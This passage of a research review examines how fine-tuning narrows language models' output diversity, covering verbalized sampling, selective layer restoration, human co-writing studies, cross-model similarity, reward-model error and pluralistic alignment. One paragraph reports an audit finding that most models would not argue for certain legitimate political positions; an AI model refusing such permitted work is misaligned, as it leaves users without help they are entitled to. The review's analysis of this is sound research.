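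The main practical limitation is that the base model's training data has to include the tags. When Springer and colleagues added them only during SFT, the 1-billion-parameter model's entropy was 7.06, much closer to the result of ordinary SFT. Their experiments also stopped after SFT, so they don't show whether the variety would survive preference fine-tuning.

### Changing the weights

In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) modify an already tuned assistant without further training. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Their method, selective layer restoration, resets one block of these layers to the base model's weights and keeps the tuned weights in the rest.

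To choose the block, they use prompts such as a request for a random whole number from 0 to 5. They measure how much probability the model gives to valid answers and how evenly it spreads that probability among them. They then pick the block with the most even spread that keeps at least 90% of the tuned model's validity score.

They tested this on versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For poems, stories and jokes, embedding diversity rose by an average of 42.5% over the tuned models, while a judge's quality scores fell by 2.1%. Averaging all the weights of the base and tuned models did worse, raising diversity by 27.3% and lowering quality by 6.0%. On questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US national park, the method increased coverage of the possible answers by 169.5% and reduced precision by 1.8%.

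These results are fairly convincing because the researchers chose the layers using random digits and letters, then measured diversity on quite different tasks. The improvement also persisted when they ran every model at a temperature of 1.5. The percentages are relative to the tuned models, though, so they don't show how much of the base model's variety came back.

### Asking for several answers at once

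Users of commercial models usually can't change the weights, but they can change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues, who also proposed typicality bias as a cause of the narrowing, recommend verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, for example, instead of asking for one joke. A variant asks only for answers with a probability below some threshold, such as 0.10, and lower thresholds give more variety.

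Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on models that included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. In creative writing, embedding diversity was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with direct prompts. The basic version lowered quality somewhat, but less in larger models, and asking those models to reason first improved quality. For poems, verbalized sampling gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than direct prompts at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, and combining it with a higher temperature helped further.

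The probabilities may not be the important part. Human raters scored the diversity of pairs of outputs from 1 to 4:

| Task | One answer per request | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement comes just from asking for five at once. Asking for more answers at once may help further. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that asked for one answer, two answers, or as many valid answers as possible, and found that the last kind gave the most varied set.

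Zhang and colleagues' sampling method may also overstate the gain for someone who makes repeated requests. For each creative prompt, they drew 30 outputs by making six requests for five answers each. A model can easily avoid repeating itself within one list. If all six requests returned the same five jokes, 83% of the pairs among the 30 outputs would still be different jokes and the mean embedding distance would be high, but a second user would get the same list as the first.

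### Is the lost variety suppressed or erased?

Zhang and colleagues argue that aligned models keep much of their original diversity and that a suitable prompt can bring it out. Their best evidence comes from poems written by Tülu 3 70B. With direct prompts, diversity fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30% throughout fine-tuning. After DPO, the model kept about two-thirds of the base model's diversity with verbalized sampling, but less than a quarter with direct prompts. The weights were the same in both cases, so the direct prompts can't have shown everything the model could write.

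Tests that compare models with people give similar results. *CogGym* (2026), a benchmark built on experiments in human cognition, asks Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the distribution of people's answers to a question and also samples the model's own answers ten times. On text tasks, the median divergence from the human distribution was 0.11 for the estimates and 0.29 for the samples. Some of this gap arises because ten samples can't reproduce a wide distribution exactly. *BehaviorBench* (2026) likewise finds that most general-purpose models describe a population's answers more accurately than they simulate them. Centaur-70B, a model trained on human behaviour, showed the opposite pattern, ranking second at simulating answers but last at describing them. Knowing a distribution and sampling from it therefore seem to be partly separate abilities, and fine-tuning can damage one more than the other.

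Different prompts can also draw out different parts of a model's range of answers. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the variety of Qwen3-8B's answers to a prompt levelled off after many more attempts when the model reasoned in a different language each time than when it always used the same one.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* concludes, more pessimistically, that changes at the time of use cannot solve the problem alone. Its evidence is the test that removed the visible reasoning from Olmo 3's Think models. The models were still asked for one answer at a time, so the test doesn't rule out that a prompt asking for several could recover the lost variety.

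These findings are compatible. Fine-tuning changes the weights so that an ordinary request leads to a narrow set of answers, but other requests to the same weights can still produce some of the others. Selective layer restoration doesn't show how much variety remains in the tuned model, because it copies weights from the base model and could be restoring variety that the tuned model had lost.

Prompting has so far recovered only part of the lost variety. Springer and colleagues compared the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 base models with their official assistant versions, at sizes up to 72 billion parameters. Asking for several stories at once, or for ideas first and then a story, made the assistants' stories more varied, but still much less varied than the base models'. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger assistants generally wrote less varied ones. These results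 don't prove that the remaining variety is gone, since a better prompt might recover it, but someone who sends a single ordinary request will still get the assistant's less varied default.

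## Do people who use these models produce more similar work?

People who write or brainstorm with a chat assistant tend to produce more similar work, but the average effect is small. It is harder to say whether preference fine-tuning is responsible, because most experiments compare a finished assistant with no AI at all. One early experiment also included a base model.

### Essays written with a base model and a tuned model

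For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced freelance writers from the United States. In each session, a writer produced three essays of about 300 words, each on a different topic, such as whether college athletes should be paid. They wrote one without help, one with OpenAI's base model davinci, and one with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. The writers produced ten essays on each of ten topics in each condition, or 300 in all.

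When a writer pressed the tab key, the software offered five continuations of the text, generated at a temperature of 0.9 for both models. Writers had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject them all. They asked about nine times and accepted a suggestion about 70% of the time, and the models supplied roughly a third of the final text. These figures were nearly the same for both models.

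To compare content, Padmakumar and He had another language model summarize each essay as a list of key points. They then calculated each essay's average similarity to the others on its topic, using Rouge-L, which measures overlap in wording, and BERTScore, which compares embeddings:

| Measure | No help | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of key points (Rouge-L) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
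| Similarity of key points (BERTScore) | 0.631 | 0.628 | 0.644 |
| Similarity of whole essays (Rouge-L) | 0.150 | 0.152 | 0.162 |
| Share of key points that were unique | 79.2% | 77.9% | 73.8% |

The tuned model raised the similarity of key points by about 8% on the Rouge-L measure. The base model raised it by 3%, which was not statistically significant, and slightly lowered it on BERTScore. (The share of unique key points depends on how alike two points must be to count as one, but the tuned model had the lowest share at every threshold tested.)

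The increase came from the text the tuned model contributed. The five suggestions it offered at a time were more alike than the base model's, with an average Rouge-L similarity of 0.20 compared with 0.11. The sentences people wrote themselves repeated common phrases no more than unaided writing did. Writers accepted both models' suggestions equally often, so acceptance rates can't explain the difference between the models, although accepting suggestions is how the narrow ones got into the essays.

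The evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. Each essay's score depends on the other essays on its topic, but the main tests treat the scores as independent. When Padmakumar and He tested each topic separately using Rouge-L, the base-model essays differed significantly from the unaided essays on five of the ten topics, about as often as the tuned-model essays did. Differences of that size can therefore arise without a consistent effect. However, a test that shuffled essays between conditions confirmed that the tuned-model essays had fewer unique key points, which makes the direction of the result more certain than its size.

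The experiment also doesn't isolate preference fine-tuning. As in the early tests by janus, the tuned model was built from code-davinci-002, not davinci. According to *GPT Lineage*, code-davinci-002's training also included computer code. Davinci and the tuned model therefore differed in their original training and in SFT as well as in preference fine-tuning.

### Better stories that are more alike

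Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence adventure story. Some worked alone, some could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

Access to one idea raised ratings of novelty by 5.4%, and access to five raised them by 8.1%. People who had scored low on a test of creativity gained the most, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing. With five ideas, the low scorers' stories were rated up to 26.6% higher for quality of writing, which put them level with those of the most creative writers.

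The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured how similar each story was to the average of the others in its condition, on a scale from 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points when writers were offered one AI-generated idea and by 0.72 points when they were offered up to five. These increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of scores among unaided stories, but the percentages are hard to interpret because a single unusual story can widen that range.

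The similarity probably came from GPT-4's ideas, since stories by writers with access to them were about 5% closer to those ideas. Every request on a given topic used the same prompt, so the experiment exposed writers directly to GPT-4's low per-prompt diversity. Writers might have received more varied ideas if they could have described what they wanted.

The stories could seem more novel even though they were more alike, because each rater read only six of them, two on each of three topics, and had little chance to notice a pattern that ran through hundreds. If many writers adopted the same tool, readers might come to recognize its plots, and the gain in novelty could shrink.

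Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each writer has a reason to use AI but the pool of stories becomes narrower as more writers do. Their experiment supports both claims, but it doesn't show that readers would be worse off overall, because they also enjoyed the AI-assisted stories more. The overall effect would depend on how many stories they read and how much they value variety.

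The pattern also appears in brainstorming. *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) analysed answers from 33 people to questions such as how to make a stuffed toy more fun. Each person used ChatGPT for half the tasks and, for the other half, Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with cryptic advice such as "Turn it upside down".

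People produced about 15% more ideas with ChatGPT than with the cards, and each person's ideas were just as varied. But the ideas were more alike across the group (d = 0.47, p = 0.038). Anderson and colleagues suggest that people can notice when they repeat themselves and correct for it, but can't see the ideas others get from ChatGPT. The study is small, and it found no clear difference in the number of ideas that only one participant had. The cards may also have made ideas more varied than they would have been with no tool.

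Neither study included a base model, so they show what can happen when people use a finished assistant, but not which stage of its training causes it.

### When does the effect appear?

A meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people working with and without AI. It found a small but significant increase in similarity with AI. The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker when they listed unusual uses for an object.

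Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer included comparisons of essays and artworks produced outside the laboratory before and after AI tools became common. These comparisons showed a small, significant fall in diversity. Other studies suggested that people's ideas stayed more alike even after they stopped using AI. Both findings rest on only a few studies.

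*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) links the rate of AI adoption to reduced variation in the complexity of people's writing, with the strongest associations in Reddit posts and scientific preprints. According to a summary in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), the study covered 880,000 texts and found that writing became more uniform while its core content stayed the same. Other changes over the same period could have contributed to this narrowing, which is of style rather than ideas.

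*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) found the opposite effect in a large experiment. Participants saw a set of example ideas and then thought of new uses for an everyday object. Including AI ideas among the human examples made the participants' ideas more diverse and left their average creativity unchanged. The AI ideas widened the range of examples, but participants still had to come up with their own answers, whereas in the essay experiment AI text went directly into the finished work.

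Whether people who use these models produce more similar work seems to depend heavily on what they hand over to the model. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), a preregistered study of metaphors, found that the pool of metaphors narrowed when AI supplied the ideas but not when people supplied them and AI polished the wording. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), a randomized trial, found that essays by heavy users of AI formed a small, separate cluster, while essays by people who only consulted the model were closer to unaided ones. This comparison is less reliable than one between randomly assigned groups, because heavy and light users may have differed to begin with.

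Incentives can change how much of the writing people leave to AI. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports two studies in which rewarding originality made AI users' writing more diverse, although the increase was significant only in the larger study. The gain was associated with using less of the AI's text, not with giving up the tool. The writing was still less diverse than that of people working alone, and its technical quality fell somewhat.

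The gap is much larger for text written entirely by AI. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), Moon, Green and Kushlev found that each human essay added about two to eight times as much to collective diversity as a GPT-4 essay. The effects in co-writing experiments may be smaller because people's own contributions dilute the model's.

### Would switching to another model help?

If each company's model had its own narrow set of ideas, a population could regain variety by using many models. Suppose users are spread evenly over m models. Let w be the chance that two answers from the same model share an idea, and b the chance that answers from two different models do. The chance that two randomly chosen users get the same idea is then

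$$P = \frac{w}{m} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right) b$$

If two users of the same model have a 30% chance of getting the same idea (w = 0.30), spreading users evenly over five models with no ideas in common cuts the chance for any two users to 6%. But if users of different models have a 25% chance of getting the same idea (b = 0.25), the overall chance falls only to 26%, and adding more models can't bring it below 25%. A dissatisfied user who switches provider will also often get the same idea again.

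Jiang and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how similar models are. They extracted 26,070 open-ended prompts from real conversations with GPT-4 and selected 100 for their main tests, in which each of 25 models answered each prompt 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a prompt was above 0.8. Answers from different companies could be almost as close. The average between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o was 0.81, and the two models used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. (The most striking example, an identical nine-word motto, came from two Qwen models made by the same company, so it doesn't bear on switching provider.)

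Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each prompt and counted the models that had produced them. The average was about eight. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the models were interchangeable, whereas it would be one if each model had a completely separate style. The models' styles are therefore distinguishable but overlap.

Shared topics and formats inflate all these similarity scores, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that they don't account for the whole effect. Pairs of answers in the Hivemind study scored above 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. But the study's least similar pairs of models averaged 0.71, about the same as the median similarity between different ideas (0.70 to 0.72). Switching between such models may therefore provide real variety, even if switching between the most similar ones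 does not.

The metaphors about time show how little switching models can help in an extreme case. About 80% of answers from the newer models, which came from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, mentioned a river, so two answers drawn at random would both mention one about 65% of the time. This figure is not typical, because time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

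Other comparisons also found overlap between the outputs of models from different providers. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that better prompts could make individual ideas more novel, but solutions from different models remained similar and leaned heavily towards digital technology. Dolan describes an experiment by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett in which 22 chatbots and 102 people took the same creativity tests. The chatbots' answers were significantly more alike than the people's.

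Lennart Meincke, a researcher quoted by Knowledge at Wharton, nevertheless advises people to brainstorm with several models and to start from human ideas. According to the formula, trying several models helps whenever b is lower than w, but the gain may be modest, and changing the request may help more. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings that asked for originality in different ways. Among the answers the researchers could classify, the most effective rewordings reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and the researchers did not measure quality.

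### How reward models score contested answers

Training could make models alike through reward models that favour one answer when people like several equally. To examine this, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs. They compared these with scores from six reward models and four language models acting as judges, and with the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to the answers.

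All three kinds of score tracked average human ratings less well when answers were of similar quality or when annotators disagreed about them. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models and judges handle such answers poorly, which could lead training to overvalue one of several equally good answers. Under the RLHF formula with β = 0.1, a mistaken reward gap of only 0.2 makes one of two otherwise equal answers about seven times as likely.

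Part of the drop is a statistical effect, though. If the true quality of a set of answers and a reward model's error both have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71. If quality varies half as much and the error stays the same, the correlation is only 0.45. Selecting answers of similar quality reduces this variation directly. Selecting answers that divide annotators probably reduces it too, because such answers tend to have average ratings near the middle of the scale. The results therefore show that reward models are unreliable guides to small differences in quality, but not that they make larger errors on contested answers.

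These correlations also don't show whether different companies' reward models make the same errors. Independent errors would push each model towards different answers, making its own outputs more alike (raising w) but leaving them unlike other models' outputs (low b). Only shared errors would make different companies' models converge on the same answers.

Each model would give a narrow range of answers, but that range would differ from model to model. Only shared errors would make different companies' models converge on the same answers.

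### Is preference fine-tuning responsible?

Jiang and colleagues don't determine why different models produce similar output, but they mention shared data and contamination from synthetic text as possible causes. Researchers can't settle the question with commercial models, because companies rarely release the untuned versions. PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* makes the same point about Wenger and Kenett's experiment, noting that unaligned models might behave differently.

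Shared training data can explain why different models give similar answers, but not why each model's own answers vary so little. If two base models imitated the same web text perfectly, they would have the same distribution, so the similarity between outputs from different models (b) would equal the similarity between outputs from the same model (w). Both could still be low, because two users would get the same idea only as often as two writers on the web have it. Fine-tuning that concentrates each model on its most common answers raises w, and it also raises b if the models started out alike. On this account, shared data and fine-tuning together produce the similarity.

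Some of the concentration may reflect human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that faithfully reflects human writing would often do so too. A matched set of human answers would show how often people make this comparison, but collecting one has become difficult. In a small pilot, the researchers suspected that most of the crowd workers' answers were AI-generated, and they did not use those answers as a baseline.

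Shared teacher models are another plausible cause. If several developers fine-tune on answers from the same chatbot, their models will learn its most common ideas during SFT, before any preference fine-tuning. This matters because stage-by-stage measurements of Olmo 3 found that SFT accounted for most of its loss of diversity.

The essay experiment remains the most direct evidence that tuning affects people's work, but it can't separate the effect of SFT from that of preference fine-tuning. Repeating the experiment with the base, SFT and DPO checkpoints of one open model would separate the two. Comparing answers from several developers' models at each training stage would show when the models begin to converge.

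## Is homogenization an alignment failure when users disagree?

Alignment usually means making an AI system act in line with human intentions and values. When people's values conflict, this definition doesn't determine whose values count or how a model should handle the conflict. A model with very uniform answers can therefore meet one reasonable standard of alignment and badly fail another.

### Three kinds of pluralism

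Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three aims for a model whose users disagree. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, often combined in one reply. (The Overton window is the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable.) An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if many people agree with it. A steerably pluralistic model adopts a perspective on request, such as a school of philosophy or the values of some group, and answers consistently with it. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer y to a question x about as often as a chosen population G does:

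$$\pi(y \mid x) \approx P_G(y \mid x)$$

To illustrate the three aims, Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose that 55% of residents want to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 15% want to keep current access for cars. Three imaginary models could respond like this:

| Behaviour | Overton | Steerable | Distributional |
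|---|---|---|---|
| Always explains all three positions, even when a user asks it to argue for one | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Picks one position at random with probabilities of 55%, 30% and 15%, whatever the user requests | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Recommends broad expansion by default, but argues well for any position on request | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Someone who collected many answers from the random model would see all three positions, but a resident who asks once sees only one.

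### A single reward picks a winner

Developers usually combine all labellers' judgements into one reward. Halpern and colleagues point out that when labellers truly disagree, fitting this reward is like holding an election, with the fitting method as the voting rule.

Suppose the residents rank the three positions as follows:

| Share of residents | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
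| 55% | Broad expansion | Exemptions | Current access |
| 30% | Exemptions | Current access | Broad expansion |
| 15% | Current access | Exemptions | Broad expansion |

If the residents label every pair equally often, the best-fitting reward for exemptions is 0.28 higher than for broad expansion and 0.99 higher than for current access. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives each position equally often, the ideal tuned model recommends exemptions 94% of the time, broad expansion 6% of the time and current access about once in 22,000 answers. Although 55% of residents prefer broad expansion, exemptions get the highest reward because nobody ranks them last. The small β magnifies their lead, as it did in the 80/20 case.

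If developers first reduce each comparison to a majority vote, broad expansion wins instead, because 55% of residents prefer it to each alternative. Halpern and colleagues identify this method as the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of head-to-head contests they win.

The winner can also depend on which answers the developers collected for comparison. If fewer than one in seven of those answers supported current access, broad expansion would beat exemptions even without the majority vote. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicate answers, which are common in language model output, can shift rewards in this way.

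The main argument for calling homogenization a failure is that nobody decided the model should almost never produce arguments for current access. That outcome follows from technical choices about labels, sampling and β.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest making the choice explicit by modelling people's preferences separately and combining them with a stated welfare function, such as

$$w_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

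Here u is each person's satisfaction with an answer. At α = 0, the function is the average satisfaction, and as α grows, it approaches the satisfaction of the least satisfied person. Suppose residents give their first choice a 1, their second choice 0.5 and their last choice 0, and everyone gives 0.6 to an answer that explains all three positions. Exemptions have the higher average (0.65 against 0.6), but the answer that explains all three has the higher minimum (0.6 against 0.5). Changing the welfare function can therefore change which answer scores highest, but maximizing any of these functions still selects one answer instead of reproducing the residents' spread of views.

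### Whose opinions survived?

An early test used opinion polls. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys. They compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the options with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. For a question with N ordered options, their similarity score is

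$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where W is the average number of steps that probability must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose 60% of people choose the first of four options and 40% choose the second. A model that always chooses the first scores 1 − 0.4/3, or 0.87, so a score can look high even when a model omits a large minority.

OpenAI's text-davinci-003, tuned with RLHF, matched public opinion less well than the base model, davinci. Its similarity score was 0.661 for very conservative respondents and 0.711 for very liberal ones, compared with 0.772 and 0.768 for davinci. The tuned model typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and its answers were close to the most common views of liberals and moderates. Prompting models to answer as members of a group improved the match only modestly.

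These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they don't isolate the effect of tuning, because davinci was not the base model for text-davinci-003. AI21's tuned model also behaved much like the company's base models.

Sorensen and colleagues later compared open models with their tuned versions on questions from international surveys. They measured the gap between each model's answers and people's answers with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For US respondents, the distance rose after tuning from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. It also rose from 0.38 for the original LLaMA to 0.41 for Alpaca and 0.52 for Tülu, which were tuned with only SFT. SFT alone can therefore also move a model away from the public's spread of opinion.

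### Many individuals or one noisy average?

A model's answers can vary without representing different people. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, 2024) tested for this by simulating populations with personas, unrelated text in the prompt, or higher temperatures. In one task, each of 150 simulated people twice named the colour they most associated with each of 199 words. A real person's two answers are usually closer to each other than to a stranger's. If a simulated person's answers are no closer, the simulated people are repeated draws from one distribution.

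Murthy and colleagues scored the gap between variation within individuals and variation across the population. Real people scored 15.8, and no model scored close to that. Preference-tuned models scored about 0.5 lower on average than the models they were paired with. This reduction is statistically significant but small compared with the difference between models and people, so most of that difference must have other causes.

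In a second task, simulated people judged which of two animals or politicians was more like a third. Murthy and colleagues then estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of each item. For real people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference tuning lowered it by about 0.08 for the simulated people. They disagreed with one another at least as often as real people do, but their disagreements rarely divided them into consistent groups.

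The study covers five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, and in three of the pairs the models differ in more than preference tuning. The Gemma pair did not follow the overall pattern in some conditions, perhaps because Google had already used RLHF on the model treated as untuned.

### Newer tests of distributional alignment

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of human answers and tested how well 45 models could predict a group's responses. In its basic form, the score is

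$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P, Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P, U)}\right)$$

P is the human distribution, Q is the model's prediction, and U is an even split. Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. A perfect prediction scores 100, and an even split scores 0. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

Instruction tuning, which here includes SFT and preference fine-tuning, improved predictions on questions where people mostly agreed and worsened them where people were divided. If a tuned model puts 95% on the more popular of two options, its prediction is off by 5 percentage points when 90% of people choose that option, but by 40 when only 55% do. Hu and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models follow the instructions better but also lowers their entropy, which hurts their predictions.

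SimBench read the base models' predictions from token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages. Other tests have found that a model can often describe a range of opinion more accurately than it reproduces it in its own answers, so SimBench may understate the narrowing that users encounter.

In a larger study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used data from 208,021 participants to test how well base models and their post-trained versions predict individual choices in psychology experiments. Instruction-tuned models predicted people's responses slightly worse than their base models did (d = 0.11 on average). The gap has grown across generations of Qwen models, from 0.02 for Qwen2 to 0.16 for Qwen3.5.

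Narrowing alone doesn't explain this result. If tuning had only narrowed the models' predictions, their top prediction would match the human response as often as before. Binz and colleagues found that it matched less often, so tuning must also have changed which response the models ranked first. Some of that change may be welcome, because people in these experiments make errors that users wouldn't want an assistant to copy.

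The direction of change also depends on the population. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) compared four training stages of OLMo 2 7B. After post-training, the model's answers matched respondents' answers less closely on two surveys, including the Pew questions, but more closely on the World Values Survey.

Further training can partly restore the match between a model's answers and the distribution of human answers. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on the Pew data, which reduced the average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions outside its training data, but a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its creative ability. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that Gemma and Qwen chat models were worse calibrated than their base models in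 all ten comparisons. Models trained with the paper's method were the best calibrated in 9 of 15 comparisons.

### Can one answer replace many?

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) provide the main evidence against calling the narrowing a failure. They sampled five answers per question from Llama 2 7B and its chat version. On 434 contested yes-or-no questions, the base model mostly took one side, while the chat model presented both much more often. The chat model's answers were more alike, but they were also longer, averaging 412 words compared with 37 for the base model.

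Lake and colleagues then checked whether tuning had removed useful content. On 50 open-ended questions, they used GPT-4 to judge how much of each base-model answer the chat model's answer covered and how helpful the base-model answer was. Base-model answers with content missing from the chat model's answer tended to be unhelpful. Lake and colleagues conclude that tuning reduced distributional pluralism but increased Overton pluralism, because one long answer now included content that had been spread across several.

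Sixteen balanced answers to one question would closely resemble each other, and an embedding distance could not distinguish them from 16 copies of a one-sided answer. This is a serious problem for interpreting the diversity loss measured on contested questions in Olmo 3.

However, an answer that presents both sides may still leave views out. A reply that gives arguments for and against car-free streets could omit exemptions. GPT-4 may also have rated some unfamiliar but legitimate views as unhelpful, because developers had tuned it on human preferences too. The test for missing content used mostly general questions and requests for advice, not the 434 contested questions.

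A more direct test asks people whether an answer represents them. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked a representative US sample of 1,208 people to rate eight models' answers to 60 questions. They grouped participants by opinion and counted a group as represented if its ratings of an answer passed a threshold. The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, where 1 means that every group feels represented. These finished assistants fall well short of Overton pluralism, but the study included no base models, so it doesn't show whether tuning made them worse. Base models that usually give one side would probably score even lower.

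Training can also aim for this kind of answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses RLHF to teach a single small model to present several perspectives. If labellers prefer balanced answers, ordinary preference fine-tuning could also encourage them. Sorensen and colleagues caution that people also tend to prefer assertive answers, which would counteract that effect.

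### When narrowing is intended

Developers don't want a model to deny established facts at the rate the public denies them. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a distributionally pluralistic model would repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and that a badly drawn Overton window can create false balance. Santurkar and colleagues likewise present their similarity score as a way to investigate models, not a target to maximize. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) proposes that answers to political questions instead aim for approval from people on all opposing sides. A model could meet that target by giving nearly the same answer every time.

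This defence works for false or dangerous answers, but the positions on car-free streets are neither. Some restrictions in current models also lack an obvious safety rationale. *POW* (2025) found that most of the models it audited would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, left-wing or right-wing, or for positions that combined right-wing economics with social liberalism. A developer might defend the restriction on authoritarian arguments as a safety measure, but the restriction on economically right-wing, socially liberal ones is harder to justify.

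### Random answers and personalization

A model that matches the distribution of views in a population can serve individual users badly. A resident who asks about car-free streets gains little from a position drawn at random, and may not realize that a neighbour would get different advice. Sorensen and colleagues agree that this randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control, as in customer support.

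Giving everyone the same position is also a problem, because one model may advise millions of people. For a single user, an answer that covers the reasonable positions avoids both problems. Matching a population's split of opinion matters more when someone will use the whole set of answers, for example to pilot a survey or simulate an electorate. Soft Preference Learning can reproduce the labellers' split, so it would suit those uses better than advice.

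Personalization is another possible solution. If a model adapts to each user, a narrow default does little harm, because people who dislike the default get something else. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalization as a form of steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a separate aim, because predicting what one user wants doesn't show that a model represents a population.

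How well personalization works depends on what the model knows about the user. Binz and colleagues added details such as age, gender, nationality and education to their prompts, and predictions of individual behaviour hardly changed (d between −0.02 and 0.02). This is evidence against personalizing by demographic profile, but not against using a person's stated wishes or past choices.

Steering a model toward a group's views can also help some groups more than others. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) steered models with examples of a group's views. Accuracy rose on average, but there was no significant gain for Nigeria, Russia or US political independents. On the opinion surveys, they counted a prediction as correct if it matched the group's most common answer, so a model could score perfectly without reflecting disagreement within the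 group.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) raise a more basic objection in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, arguing that pluralism requires disagreement to stay visible within a conversation. A model that told each resident what they already thought would match the city's 55/30/15 split exactly, but no resident would see a different view. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* provides some support, finding that models cover fewer viewpoints once a user reveals a belief. The objection applies mainly to contested questions, since personalizing tone or level of detail doesn't raise this problem.

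Personalization also depends on training data that contains the less common preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that existing ways of collecting preferences leave models unable to learn some of them. It treats the ability to represent diverse preferences as a necessary step towards pluralistic alignment, but does not recommend that models adapt to every preference.

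### Variety is not representation

A high Vendi score doesn't show that minority views are present. Suppose a model gives 16 answers about car-free streets that all support broad expansion, each with a different argument, such as cleaner air, safer cycling or busier shops. If the embedding treats the arguments as entirely dissimilar, the Vendi score is 16. Another model gives nine answers for broad expansion, five for exemptions and two for current access, always wording each position the same way. Its score is only about 2.6, although only this model includes the minority positions.

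A model can match the overall population perfectly and still be wrong about the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups are the same size, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second choose option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second still matches the overall 50/50 split, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

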